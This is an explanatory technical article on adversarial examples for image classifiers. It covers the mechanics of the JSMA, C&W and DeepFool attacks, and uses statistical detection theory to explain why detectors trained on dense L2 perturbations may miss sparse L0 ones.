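# Why adversarial-example detectors trained on dense L2 attacks can miss sparse L0 attacks such as JSMA

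## Dense attacks, sparse attacks and how a detector is trained

An adversarial example is an input altered to make a classifier get it wrong. In most of the research, the classifier is a neural network that sorts images into classes, and a person can still recognise the altered image. The perturbation is the value-by-value difference between the altered input and the original.

One defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a separate system that decides whether an attack has altered an input. Developers commonly run a known attack on a set of images and then train the detector to distinguish the results from clean images. However, an attacker may use a different attack, and attacks differ greatly in how they alter an image. Dense attacks change nearly all input values by small amounts, while sparse attacks change only a few values, usually by large amounts. Experiments,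 most of them from 2017 to 2022, have given conflicting results on whether a detector trained on dense attacks also catches sparse ones.

Many of these experiments use two collections of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so an image has 784 values. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels. Every pixel has red, green and blue values, so an image has 3,072 values. Researchers usually scale each value to between 0 and 1.

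### Measuring a perturbation

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) lists the three measures of perturbation size most common in the literature. Here δ is the perturbation and δᵢ is the change to the i-th value.

- The L0 norm is the number of values with δᵢ ≠ 0. It ignores how large the changes are.
- The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …). It can stay small when many values change slightly.
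- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|. It ignores how many values change.

Papers differ on what L0 counts in a colour image. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values differs. The original JSMA, the main sparse attack in this literature, counts colour values, so a pixel altered in all three colours counts three times. The L0 figure for the same change can therefore be up to three times larger depending on the unit, which authors do not always give.

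### Two dense attacks: C&W L2 and DeepFool

The C&W L2 attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, turns the search for an adversarial example into a minimisation problem. The attacker picks a target class t, the wrong answer that the classifier should give, and looks for the δ that minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The Z are the logits, the raw class scores that a final step called softmax converts into probabilities. The term f is positive as long as some other class outscores the target. The constant κ sets the margin by which the target should win, and Carlini and Wagner mostly use zero. The constant c weighs success against length; they search for a small c that still works, in 20 rounds of halving. To keep each value between 0 and 1 they write x + δ as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w instead. The squared length is what makes the result dense.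 The cost δᵢ² is almost flat near zero, so a first tiny change to any value is nearly free, and the search ends up nudging almost every value to which the classifier responds. (Some of the smallest nudges vanish when the attacker rounds the image to 256 brightness levels.)

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) introduced DeepFool, an attack that has no preset target class and moves an image toward the nearest wrong class. For a linear classifier with two classes, where the sign of f(x) = w·x + b gives the label, the shortest path to the boundary is perpendicular to it, and the perturbation is −f(x)w/‖w‖₂². This changes every input value with a non-zero weight, in proportion to that weight. A neural network is not linear, so DeepFool approximates it by a linear function around the current image, computes the distance to the boundary with each other class, steps to the closest boundary,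 and repeats until the label changes. It lengthens the final perturbation by 2% to push the image across the boundary. The procedure is greedy and does not guarantee the shortest perturbation. On one CIFAR-10 network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured an average perturbation length of 2.3% of the image's length, against 12% for the older fast gradient sign method.

The older method, FGSM, changes every input value by the same amount ε in a single step, up or down according to the sign of the gradient of the classifier's loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one brings the total change back within a fixed bound. Both attacks are dense, but they limit the L-infinity norm of the change, not its L2 norm.

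### JSMA step by step

Unlike a dense attack, a sparse attack on the linear classifier tries to cross the boundary by changing as few values as possible. The attacker would rank the values by how much each could contribute, which is its weight times the room left before it reaches 0 or 1, and push the highest-ranked ones to that limit until the answer flips. The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* by Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), applies a similar idea to neural networks.

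It begins with the Jacobian, a table with one entry for each pair of an input value i and a class j. The entry ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ gives the rate at which the score of class j rises as value i increases. From this table the attacker computes two numbers for each input value:

- aᵢ = ∂Zₜ/∂xᵢ, the effect on the target class t;
- bᵢ = the sum of ∂Zⱼ/∂xᵢ over all other classes j.

The saliency of value i is then

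S[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and S[i] = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise.

The condition on aᵢ discards values whose increase would lower the target's score, and the condition on bᵢ discards those whose increase would raise the combined score of the other classes. The remaining values rank highest when increasing them both raises the target's score and lowers the combined score of the other classes.

Papernot and colleagues compute the map from logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives, which degrade the map. With probabilities, the two conditions would also be equivalent. Because probabilities sum to one, any increase in the target's probability is matched by an equal total decrease in the others, so bᵢ would always equal −aᵢ.

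Few single values pass both conditions, so the practical version scores pairs. In an example from Papernot and colleagues, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1 and fails because b is positive. Another has a = −0.5 and b = −6 and fails because a is negative. Their sums, a = 4.5 and b = −5.9, pass with a score of about 26.6. At each step the algorithm takes the best pair, adds a fixed amount θ to both values and recomputes the Jacobian. It is greedy because it never undoes a choice. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) restates the single-value and pair versions and notes that the implementation clips each new value to the valid range. With θ = 1 and values between 0 and 1, clipping sends every selected value straight to its maximum.

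The loop ends when the classifier outputs the target class, when no values are left to change, or when the share of changed values reaches a cap. This cap is Υ in the original paper and usually γ in later work. Papernot and colleagues set it at 14.5% for MNIST, which allows 56 steps and at most 112 changed pixels, after finding that a higher cap hardly raised the success rate. The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts, and the successful examples changed 4.02% of the values on average, about 32 of 784. Lowering pixel values instead of raising them succeeded less often, in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts.

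The phrase "a few pixels" comes from results like these, but the number of changes JSMA makes varies with its settings, the classifier and the target class. Zuo, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples*, ran JSMA with θ = 1 and γ = 0.1, as two earlier papers on detectors had done. On CIFAR-10, a cap of 0.1 allows up to 307 of the 3,072 values to change. If each were in a different pixel, 30% of the pixels would change. The attack normally stops well before the cap. Carlini and Wagner, who counted successes regardless of the amount of change, found that JSMA needed an average of 58 changes on CIFAR-10 for a random target and 150 for the hardest one (they do not say whether these are pixels or colour values). A variant that uses probabilities instead of logits needed an average of 110 for a random target. Attacks called "JSMA" in detector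 papers can therefore differ considerably in sparsity, so comparing results requires checking θ, γ and the version used.

A second widely used sparse attack, C&W L0, works in the opposite direction from JSMA. It runs the C&W L2 attack on the whole image, finds the pixel whose change contributes least, freezes that pixel at its original value, and repeats until the L2 attack fails. On the same CIFAR-10 classifier it needed 13 changes on average. It also runs on large photographs. JSMA does not, because its search over pairs in an image of 299 by 299 colour pixels would take about 2³⁶ operations at every step, by Carlini and Wagner's estimate. This is presumably one reason tests of detectors against JSMA use small images.

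### Which perturbation is larger?

A sparse perturbation changes fewer values than a dense one, but its L2 length is often larger. If a dense perturbation of L2 length 1.0 is spread evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each value changes by 1/√3072, or about 0.018 on a 0-to-1 scale, which is less than five of the 255 brightness steps. A sparse perturbation that changes only 30 values by 0.8 each has a length of 0.8 × √30, or about 4.4. To stay within a length of 1.0, it could change those 30 values by no more than 0.18 each.

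Measured sizes also suggest that JSMA's perturbations are longer in L2 than those of dense attacks, if we assume a size for each JSMA change. Carlini and Wagner report an average L2 length on CIFAR-10 of 0.33 for their L2 attack with a random target and 0.85 for DeepFool, but give none for JSMA. Since k changes of size a have length a√k, JSMA's 58 changes would have a length of about 6.1 at 0.8 each, and 2.3 at 0.3 each. A sparse perturbation can be shorter, as two changes of 0.7 come to just under 1.0. But JSMA at θ = 1 pushes values to their maximum, and Zuo and colleagues regard large changes to the altered pixels as an inherent weakness of L0 attacks, because the L0 norm doesn't limit the size of those changes.

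Carlini and Wagner describe their L0 examples on MNIST as visibly altered and nearly all their L2 examples as indistinguishable from the originals. So if a detector catches dense attacks but misses JSMA, the arrangement of JSMA's changes is a more likely cause than their size. Statisticians have long used different tests for dense and sparse signals.

### Training and scoring a detector

A supervised detector learns from labelled examples of clean and attacked inputs. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, describe a typical procedure. They trained an image classifier on 49,000 images and kept 1,000 more for fitting the detector and 10,000 for testing it. They discarded the images the classifier already got wrong and ran an attack on each of the rest. Then they passed the clean and attacked images through the classifier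 and recorded features, which are numbers that summarise what happens inside the network.

The NNIF detector finds the training images that most helped or harmed the classifier's prediction and records how close their internal activations are to those of the input. The paper that introduced NNIF compared it with three other detectors. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the input's activations are from the typical activations of the nearest class. DkNN checks whether the nearest training images have the predicted label. LID estimates how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance from the input.

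The last step fits a binary classifier to equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Here it is logistic regression, which outputs

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …))),

where the φ are the features and p is the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b.

Those weights reflect only the attack that supplied the examples, so they may not suit a different attack. For example, a detector might have two features, φ₁ for faint noise across the image and φ₂ for isolated jumps in brightness. Dense examples raise φ₁ and barely change φ₂, so training puts most of the weight on φ₁ and leaves w₂ near zero. A JSMA image raises φ₂, which now has little effect on the detector's score, so the detector may miss it. If the features instead measure how far an image's activations in the network are from those typical of its class, dense and sparse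 attacks may both raise them, and the same weights will still work.

Researchers score detectors by accuracy, detection rate and false positive rate. Accuracy is the share of all inputs that the detector labels correctly. With equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, a coin toss scores 50%. The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it wrongly flags. Zuo and colleagues stress the false positive rate because most inputs in practice are clean. If one image in 1,000 is adversarial, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% raises about 50 false alarms for each adversarial image.

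All of these depend on a threshold, the value of p above which the detector raises an alarm, but AUC does not. AUC is the probability that a random adversarial input scores above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Many papers print it as a percentage. Not needing a threshold is convenient, but it can hide a failure. Suppose every JSMA image scores above every clean image but below the threshold the developer chose for dense attacks. The AUC is then perfect, but the detection rate is zero. The false positive rate doesn't reveal this failure either, because it depends only on clean inputs.

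### Transfer loss

Call the attack whose examples trained the detector the source attack s, and the attack on which someone tests it the target attack t. (This has nothing to do with the target class of JSMA.) Write A(s→t) for the score on t of a detector trained on s. The transfer loss is

A(t→t) − A(s→t),

the score of a detector trained on the target attack minus the score of the same detector trained on the source attack, with both tested on the target attack.

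A simpler comparison takes one trained detector and looks at how far its score falls from one attack to the other, A(s→s) − A(s→t). That fall mixes two things:

A(s→s) − A(s→t) = [A(s→s) − A(t→t)] + [A(t→t) − A(s→t)].

The bracket on the right is the transfer loss. The other bracket measures how much harder the target attack is for this detector even after training on it, and can be positive or negative. Cohen and colleagues trained detectors on FGSM and tested them on JSMA, and their results show how much the two comparisons can differ. The figures are AUC in per cent, and CIFAR-100 is a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

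| Detector and data | FGSM→FGSM | FGSM→JSMA | JSMA→JSMA | Fall between attacks | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNIF, CIFAR-10, one layer | 87.75 | 94.81 | 97.67 | −7.06 | 2.86 |
| DkNN, CIFAR-100, one layer | 93.65 | 83.16 | 83.46 | 10.49 | 0.30 |
| Mahalanobis, CIFAR-100, all layers | 99.87 | 82.26 | 96.44 | 17.61 | 14.18 |

NNIF scores better on JSMA than on the attack it was trained on, but training on JSMA would still have raised its JSMA score by almost three points. DkNN drops by more than ten points, and training on JSMA recovers only 0.30 points, so little of the drop is a failure to generalise. Its features separate JSMA images poorly whatever the training. The Mahalanobis detector is the only one whose drop comes mostly from the change of attack.

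FGSM is a dense attack but not an L2 one, so the table illustrates the measure without settling how a detector trained on C&W L2 or DeepFool would perform. Cohen and colleagues also tuned each detector's settings separately for each attack. For NNIF on CIFAR-10, they used the 50 most influential training images against FGSM and 200 against JSMA, so some of its small loss may come from the settings rather than the fitted weights. The Mahalanobis detector on CIFAR-100 has the largest loss in the table, but they list the same setting for both attacks, so that explanation is less likely there.

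## What statistical theory says about finding small spread-out changes and large isolated ones

Statisticians studied a simpler version of the detector's task long before anyone attacked a neural network. Someone takes n measurements and wants to know whether they contain anything besides noise. Each measurement is

yᵢ = δᵢ + zᵢ,

where the zᵢ are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Either every δᵢ is zero, or there is a shift δ, which may be small in all n places or large in only k of them. In the comparison with images, z stands for the ordinary variation among clean images and δ for the perturbation. The comparison is loose, because real images look nothing like independent noise. Its advantage is that we can hold the length of the shift fixed and vary only its arrangement.

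### Three tests

The sum-of-squares test signals a change when T = Σyᵢ² is large. With noise alone, T has mean n and standard deviation √(2n), and a shift δ raises the mean by its squared length, ‖δ‖₂². For a given length, how the shift is spread across coordinates doesn't affect the distribution of T, because independent normal noise has the same distribution in every direction.

A test based on the maximum, M = max |yᵢ|, raises an alarm when any single measurement exceeds a threshold in absolute value. The threshold has to rise with the number of measurements, n, because the largest value tends to be larger in a longer list of pure noise. *STATS 300C* (Lin, 2025), notes on a course by the statistician Emmanuel Candès, gives the largest of n noise values as roughly √(2 ln n).

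A template test computes the weighted sum W = Σwᵢyᵢ, using fixed weights w scaled to length 1, and raises an alarm when W is large. With noise alone, W is standard normal, and a shift δ moves its mean to w·δ. This test is the simplest model of a trained detector. Suppose a developer fits logistic regression to clean examples and to examples that all contain the same shift δ. The logarithm of the ratio of the shifted density to the clean density is δ·y − ‖δ‖₂²/2, which is linear in y, so with enough examples the fitted weights become proportional to δ. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test with the same false alarm rate detects that shift more often than the template proportional to δ.

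### The same length in two arrangements

A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 values. A shift of length 10 adds 10/√3072, or about 0.18, to every value if it is spread evenly, or 5 to each of four values if it is concentrated in them, since √(4 × 5²) = 10. Each test gets a threshold that produces false alarms 5% of the time.

For the sum of squares, noise alone gives a mean of 3,072 and a standard deviation of √6144, about 78.4. The threshold is 3,072 + 1.645 × 78.4, or about 3,201. Either shift raises the mean by 100, to 3,172, and the standard deviation slightly, to 80.9. The threshold is then 0.36 standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that 36% of the time. (The exact chi-square calculation gives 35%.)

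The test based on the maximum needs a threshold of 4.305 for all 3,072 noise values to stay below it 95% of the time. A value raised by 5 stays below that threshold with probability 0.24, and all four raised values do so with probability of about 0.0035, so the test almost never misses the sparse shift. The dense shift raises the chance that a given value passes the threshold from 1.7 to 2.2 in 100,000. Over 3,072 values, this gives a detection rate of 6.6%, hardly above the 5% false alarm rate.

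For a template with equal weights of 1/√3072, the threshold is 1.645. The dense shift moves the mean of W to 10, so a miss is practically impossible. The sparse shift moves the mean only to 4 × 5/√3072 = 0.36, so the detection rate is 10%. The table also includes a template that matches the four altered places.

| Test (5% false alarms) | 0.18 in every place | 5 in four places |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | 36% | 36% |
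| Maximum | 7% | 99.7% |
| Template matching the dense shift | almost 100% | 10% |
| Template matching the sparse shift | 10% | almost 100% |

The sparse shift is therefore not inherently harder to detect. Among the tests that use no prior information about the shift, the maximum test on the sparse shift has the best result in the table. The low figures for the templates are also symmetrical, so sparsity alone doesn't explain them. A template fitted to one shift fails on another when the two point in different directions, regardless of which one is sparse.

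The comparison also shows how much training on a known attack helps. The sum of squares, which doesn't use the direction of a shift, detects a shift half the time when its length is about 11.4, while a matching template does so at a length of only 1.6. A developer who replaces the sum of squares with the dense template raises the detection rate on the dense shift from 36% to almost 100% and lowers it on the sparse shift from 36% to 10%. The transfer loss on the sparse shift from training on the dense shift instead is about 90 points of detection rate. In AUC the loss is 0.40, because the dense template still ranks a sparse example above a clean one 60% of the time.

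Lin gives a similar comparison with a million measurements, though the two shifts also differ in length. With four means at 5.45, the maximum test detects the shift about 94% of the time and the sum of squares about 6%. With 2,400 means at 1.1, the figures are about 6% and 66%. The longer list makes the sum of squares much less sensitive because its noise grows with √n, whereas the threshold of the maximum rises only from about 4.3 to 5.4.

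### How far a sparse shift can overlap with a flat template

The 10% figure follows from a general bound. Let the template be flat, meaning that every weight has size 1/√n, whatever its sign, and let δ be non-zero only in a set S of k places. Then

|w·δ| ≤ (1/√n) · Σ |δᵢ| over S ≤ (1/√n) · √k · ‖δ‖₂.

The second step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to bound the sum of the absolute values of the k changes by √k‖δ‖₂. Dividing by ‖δ‖₂ shows that the overlap, the cosine of the angle between the template and the shift, is at most √(k/n). The overlap reaches this bound only when all k changes have the same size and match the signs of the template. In the worked example, √(4/3072) is 0.036, so a shift of length 10 has a component of 0.36 along the template.

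Even with the length of the shift held fixed, the bound loosens quickly as k grows. If JSMA's average of 58 changes on CIFAR-10 refers to colour values, the overlap can reach 0.137, and the flat template would detect a shift of length 10 in 58 places up to 39% of the time. With 307 changes, the cap at γ = 0.1, the overlap can reach 0.316 and the detection rate 94%.

In practice, perturbations also differ in length. If every sign matches, a flat template's response w·δ to 58 changes of 0.8 each (a length of 6.1) is about 0.84, more than twice its response of 0.33 to a perfectly matched C&W L2 perturbation of average length. If the signs are unrelated to the template's, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical size of the response is ‖δ‖₂/√n, or only 0.11. So even in this simple model, a detector fitted to a dense attack may respond to JSMA more strongly than to that attack, or much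 less strongly, depending on details that the norms don't capture.

### Higher criticism

The sum of squares and the maximum can both miss a change in which a few dozen of the n values move, each by too little to stand out. The largest value may well be noise, and the total may hardly change. Higher criticism is a test for this case. Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, trace the name to the statistician John Tukey and a story he told about a young scientist who runs 250 tests and is pleased to find 11 significant at the 5% level, although chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

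Tukey's remedy was to test the number of significant results itself. Donoho and Jin extended it from the 5% level to a whole range of levels in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004). The calculation starts by turning each measurement into a p-value, the probability that noise alone would produce a value at least that extreme. It then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, p₍₁₎ to p₍ₙ₎, and computes for each i

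HCᵢ = √n · (i/n − p₍ᵢ₎) / √( p₍ᵢ₎(1 − p₍ᵢ₎) ).

If there is only noise, about a share p of the p-values should lie below p. HCᵢ measures how many standard deviations the observed share, i/n, is above this expected share. The test statistic is the largest HCᵢ, usually over the smaller half of the p-values. The analyst doesn't have to decide in advance whether the evidence will be a few extreme values or a surplus of moderately large ones.

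Applied to the worked example, noise alone puts an average of 0.19 values beyond ±4. The sparse shift adds about 3.4 more, an excess of 7.6 standard deviations. Donoho and Jin's simulated critical value for a 5% false alarm rate is 4.77 with 1,000 measurements and 4.73 with 5,000, so higher criticism, like the maximum, detects this shift over 99% of the time. For the dense shift the expected excess is only about one standard deviation at any level, and the test is weak there. (This assumes two-sided p-values. Someone who knew that every value had moved upward could use one-sided ones and do far better, which is again a matter of knowing the direction.)

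The method has a drawback for a detector that must rarely raise false alarms, because its scores under pure noise have a long tail. In the same simulations, the critical value rises from under 5 at a 5% false alarm rate to about 10 at 1% and 30 at 0.1%. Donoho and Jin often recommend a variant that takes the maximum only over p-values above 1/n, which lowers the 0.1% value to about 5. But with a few very large changes, much of the evidence is in the p-values below 1/n, which this variant excludes. In the worked example, the expected excess at p = 1/n is only 3.7 standard deviations, half the excess at ±4.

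Higher criticism is most useful for detecting changes that are both rare and weak. Donoho and Jin simulated a million measurements, of which about 1,000 had a mean of 2. Among a million measurements, pure noise reaches values near 5, so nobody could pick out the shifted ones individually. Yet the higher criticism scores with and without a signal were well separated in 100 repetitions.

### Which test works at which level of sparsity

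*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2010) works out how large effects must be for each of these tests to detect them reliably. It studies analysis of variance, the standard test of whether any of a set of variables affects an outcome. When the noise level is known, this test reduces to the sum of squares. The paper sets the number of non-zero effects out of n to k = n^(1−α), so every effect is non-zero when α = 0 and almost none are when α is close to 1. A test is reliable if its false alarm and miss probabilities both go to zero as n grows. Below a certain effect size, no test does better than random guessing.

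The theory describes three regimes, stated here for measurements with independent noise and non-zero shifts of equal size. The figures in the second column come from simple arithmetic for a CIFAR-10 image.

| Number of altered values k | With n = 3,072 | Test that reaches the limit | Smallest detectable size per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| √n or more (α ≤ ½) | 56 or more | Sum of squares | of the order of n^(1/4)/√k |
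| Between n^(1/4) and √n (½ < α < ¾) | 8 to 55 | Higher criticism | √(2(α − ½) ln n) |
| n^(1/4) or fewer (α ≥ ¾) | 7 or fewer | Higher criticism or maximum | (1 − √(1−α)) · √(2 ln n) |

The difference is clearest when only one value is altered. The sum of squares needs a change on the order of n^(1/4) to detect it, while the maximum needs one of about √(2 ln n). For 3,072 values these are 7.4 and 4.0, and for a million values 31.6 and 5.3. In the middle regime, higher criticism has a smaller advantage over the maximum than the theory's terms "powerful" and "powerless" suggest. With 25 altered values out of 3,072, the smallest detectable change according to the formulas is about 1.26 for higher criticism and 1.47 for the maximum. The formulas describe the limit of large n, so they're only a rough guide at this size. Simulations by Arias-Castro and colleagues with 10,000 and 100,000 variables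 still follow the same pattern. The sum of squares beat the maximum once k reached √n, and higher criticism remained competitive throughout.

By this definition, JSMA at these settings is at the border of the dense regime, because the number of changes it makes is close to the square root of the number of input values. It makes 58 changes on CIFAR-10, where √3072 is about 55, and an average of 32 on MNIST, where √784 is 28. C&W L0 makes 13 changes, which puts it in the middle regime. This classification is only a rough guide, since the regimes matter most for shifts that are barely detectable and JSMA's individual changes are large.

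Other work supports the claim that sparse shifts are, if anything, easier to find. *Minimax estimation of linear and quadratic functionals on sparsity classes* (2015) gives the smallest change per altered value that the best test can detect when it knows how many values changed, k, but not which ones. Multiplying by √k gives the L2 length of the whole change. Up to constant factors, this length is √(k ln(1 + n/k²)) when k is below √n, and n^(1/4) for any larger k. For n = 3,072 values, this is about 4.6 with four changes and 7.4 with 56 or more. Carpentier, Collier and colleagues (2018), in *Minimax rate of testing in sparse linear regression*, found a rate of similar form for linear regression, where the length needed for detection also grows with the number of non-zero effects.

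This division does not depend entirely on the noise being normal. *The Sparse Poisson Means Model* (2015) studies counts instead, and finds that the chi-squared test, the counterpart of the sum of squares, reaches the detection limit in the dense regime, while the maximum reaches it in the very sparse regime. Higher criticism again does well in all regimes.

A developer who doesn't know which kind of change to expect can also run two tests together. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) proposes a hybrid test that combines the p-values of the sum of squares and the maximum. The hybrid performed well at every level of sparsity in the paper's simulations. In the worked example, running the dense template and the maximum side by side, each with a 2.5% false alarm rate, detects both shifts over 99% of the time. The dense template alone misses the sparse shift because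 it relies on one learned direction, and adding the maximum fixes this with very little loss of power.

However, like the two-feature detector described earlier, a detector that learns from the dense shift how to weigh the sum of squares against the maximum will largely ignore the maximum. It then catches the sparse shift about 36% of the time, exactly as often as the dense one. The transfer loss is still over 60 points, because a detector trained on the sparse shift would have relied on the maximum.

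### What the model leaves out

Clean images don't vary like noise around a known average. A detector doesn't have the original image to compare against, so it has to identify what is unusual for images of that kind. The maximum test would be useless on raw MNIST pixels because every clean digit already contains pixels at or near full brightness, and JSMA can't push a pixel above that. For such a test to work, a developer would have to compare each pixel with the value predicted from the surrounding pixels.

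Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, which can make sparse changes easier to detect. Suppose two neighbours have a correlation of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 1. Subtracting 0.95 times the first from the second leaves noise with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.95²), or 0.31. A change to only the second pixel keeps its full size, so it stands out about three times more clearly, while an equal change to both shrinks to a twentieth of its size. The general form of this step is called whitening, and Arias-Castro and colleagues use it to extend their results to noise with known correlations. Dense adversarial noise is rarely so smooth, so it may not cancel in the same way. Sharp edges also produce large differences between neighbours in clean photographs. These give the noise heavy tails, which make a large isolated value weaker evidence of tampering than it would be under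 normal noise. *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* covers some heavy-tailed distributions, with natural scenes as an example, but it assumes that the distribution is known.

A second, more serious omission is that real attacks compute a new perturbation for each image, whereas the template relies on the attack making the same change every time. Suppose the sparse attack raises four values by 5 but picks the places at random. Averaged over many training examples, the shift is the same small amount everywhere, so the best linear weights are equal. Training on this sparse attack therefore produces the same flat template as training on the dense shift, and it catches the sparse shift only 10% of the time. The transfer loss is zero because training on the sparse attack does not improve the detector. Dense attacks can also defeat a linear template on raw pixels. If the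 signs of the changes vary at random from image to image, the average perturbation is zero, and the template learns nothing even about the attack it was trained on.

For this reason, detectors that work at all usually rely on something nonlinear, and many use the classifier's internal activations instead of the pixels. The overlap bound doesn't carry over to activations. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, a perturbation δ becomes Aδ, and a change to four pixels can alter every entry of the result. In a convolutional network, the change spreads gradually from layer to layer because each early unit depends on only a small patch. Dense and sparse attacks are also both designed to raise the score of a wrong class, so their effects on the final scores must have something in common. The shifts they cause may therefore be very similar in late layers, even though they are almost perpendicular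 in the pixels. Whether they are similar depends on the network and the features, and can't be determined from the theory of independent measurements.

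## What traces the two kinds of attack leave in pixels, frequencies and network layers

A detector can use an image's pixels, its frequencies or the activations it produces inside the classifier. Researchers have measured the traces of dense attacks in all three. For JSMA, most of the measurements concern pixels, so its effect on frequencies and layers has to be worked out partly by calculation.

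### Pixels

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, ran eleven attacks on the same 100 CIFAR-10 images and measured the perturbations. The table lists five of the attacks. For the three that need a target class (both C&W attacks and JSMA), the target was the class after the correct one in the dataset's list.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change | L2 length | Classifier's confidence |
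|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.7% | 0.016 | 0.86 | 85% |
| DeepFool | 99.5% | 0.028 | 0.24 | 73% |
| C&W L2 | 76.8% | 0.034 | 0.29 | 98% |
| C&W L0 | 1.9% | 0.650 | 2.10 | 98% |
| JSMA | 7.9% | 0.896 | 4.95 | 43% |

JSMA changed about 81 of the 1,024 pixels, and its perturbations were 17 times as long as those of C&W L2. The JSMA length is within the range estimated earlier from the number of changes. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) found a ratio of about ten on another CIFAR-10 network, with lengths of 3.64 for JSMA and 0.37 for C&W L2.

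The contrast is much weaker on MNIST, where Xu and colleagues measured a perturbation length of 2.87 for C&W L2 and 4.33 for JSMA. C&W L2 changed fewer than half of the pixels, and its largest change to any pixel averaged 0.66. A detector trained on C&W L2 examples from MNIST therefore learns from large changes to single pixels, unlike one trained on C&W L2 examples from CIFAR-10.

Because the L0 norm ignores the size of each change, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, used measures of how unevenly a perturbation is distributed. One is the Hoyer measure,

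(√N − ‖δ‖₁/‖δ‖₂) / (√N − 1),

where ‖δ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes to all N values. It is 0 when every value changes by the same amount and 1 when only one value changes. For 58 changes of 0.8 among 3,072 values it is 0.88. Adding one brightness step to each of the other 3,014 values raises the L0 norm from 58 to 3,072 but lowers the Hoyer measure only to 0.84.

They also measured smoothness, mainly by blurring the perturbation and recording how much it changed. Blurring almost erases a single altered pixel but hardly affects a gradual shift in brightness.

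The attacks in the study limit the Lp norm of the perturbation, (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p), for values of p between 1 and 2. At p = 2 this is the Euclidean length, and lower values penalize spreading a change over many pixels more heavily. For each of nine classifiers and four datasets, Duhme and colleagues set the permitted size so that accuracy fell to a third of its normal level, which let them compare perturbations that did equal damage. Smoothness rose with p and levelled off at about 1.4. Sparsity peaked near 1.3, rather than at 1 as most people would expect, and fell most steeply between 1.4 and 1.8. Some of the trend in smoothness may be a trend in size, because the formulas do not divide by the perturbation's length, and sparser perturbations tend to be longer.

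One reason for the unexpected peak is that the study used a different algorithm at p = 1. For most classifiers this algorithm, ℓ1-APGD, changed more pixels than the one used at p = 1.01, though one sentence of the paper states the opposite. The number of pixels changed also depended on the classifier. Attacks with p near 1 had to change a large share of the pixels to fool vision transformers, and almost all of the pixels when the classifier had been trained on attacked images. The study included neither JSMA nor a detector, but it shows that the norm in an attack's name is a poor guide to its sparsity, and that the same attack can be sparse against one classifier and dense against another.

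### Frequencies

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021), in *SpectralDefense*, apply it to each colour channel of an image. For a channel X of N by N pixels, the coefficient for a pair of frequencies l and k is

F(l, k) = Σ X(m, n) · e^(−2πi(lm + kn)/N),

where the sum runs over all pixel positions (m, n). Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives its position.

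Because the transform is linear, the perturbation's coefficients add to those of the original image. Suppose the attacker changes only the pixel at (m₀, n₀), by an amount a. The perturbation's sum then has only one nonzero term, a · e^(−2πi(lm₀ + kn₀)/N). The exponential has magnitude 1, so the perturbation's magnitude spectrum is flat, with the value |a| at every frequency. The pixel's location affects only the phase. By contrast, adding the same amount to every pixel changes only the coefficient at frequency zero.

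JSMA changes dozens of pixels, whose contributions to the spectrum reinforce each other at some frequencies and cancel at others. Two pixels changed by 0.8 each, for example, produce magnitudes between 0 and 1.6. But by Parseval's theorem, the root mean square of the magnitudes over all frequencies equals the perturbation's L2 length in that channel, whether the perturbation is sparse or dense. Dense noise with random signs also has a roughly flat spectrum on average, so flatness doesn't identify a sparse attack.

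A detector receives only the combined spectrum of the image and the perturbation. In photographs, low frequencies have large coefficients and high frequencies have small ones. Adding a perturbation of magnitude 0.8 to a coefficient of magnitude 10 gives a result between 9.2 and 10.8, which could easily be ordinary variation between images, but adding it to a coefficient of magnitude 0.1 gives a result between 0.7 and 0.9, at least seven times the original. A few altered pixels should therefore be most visible at high frequencies.

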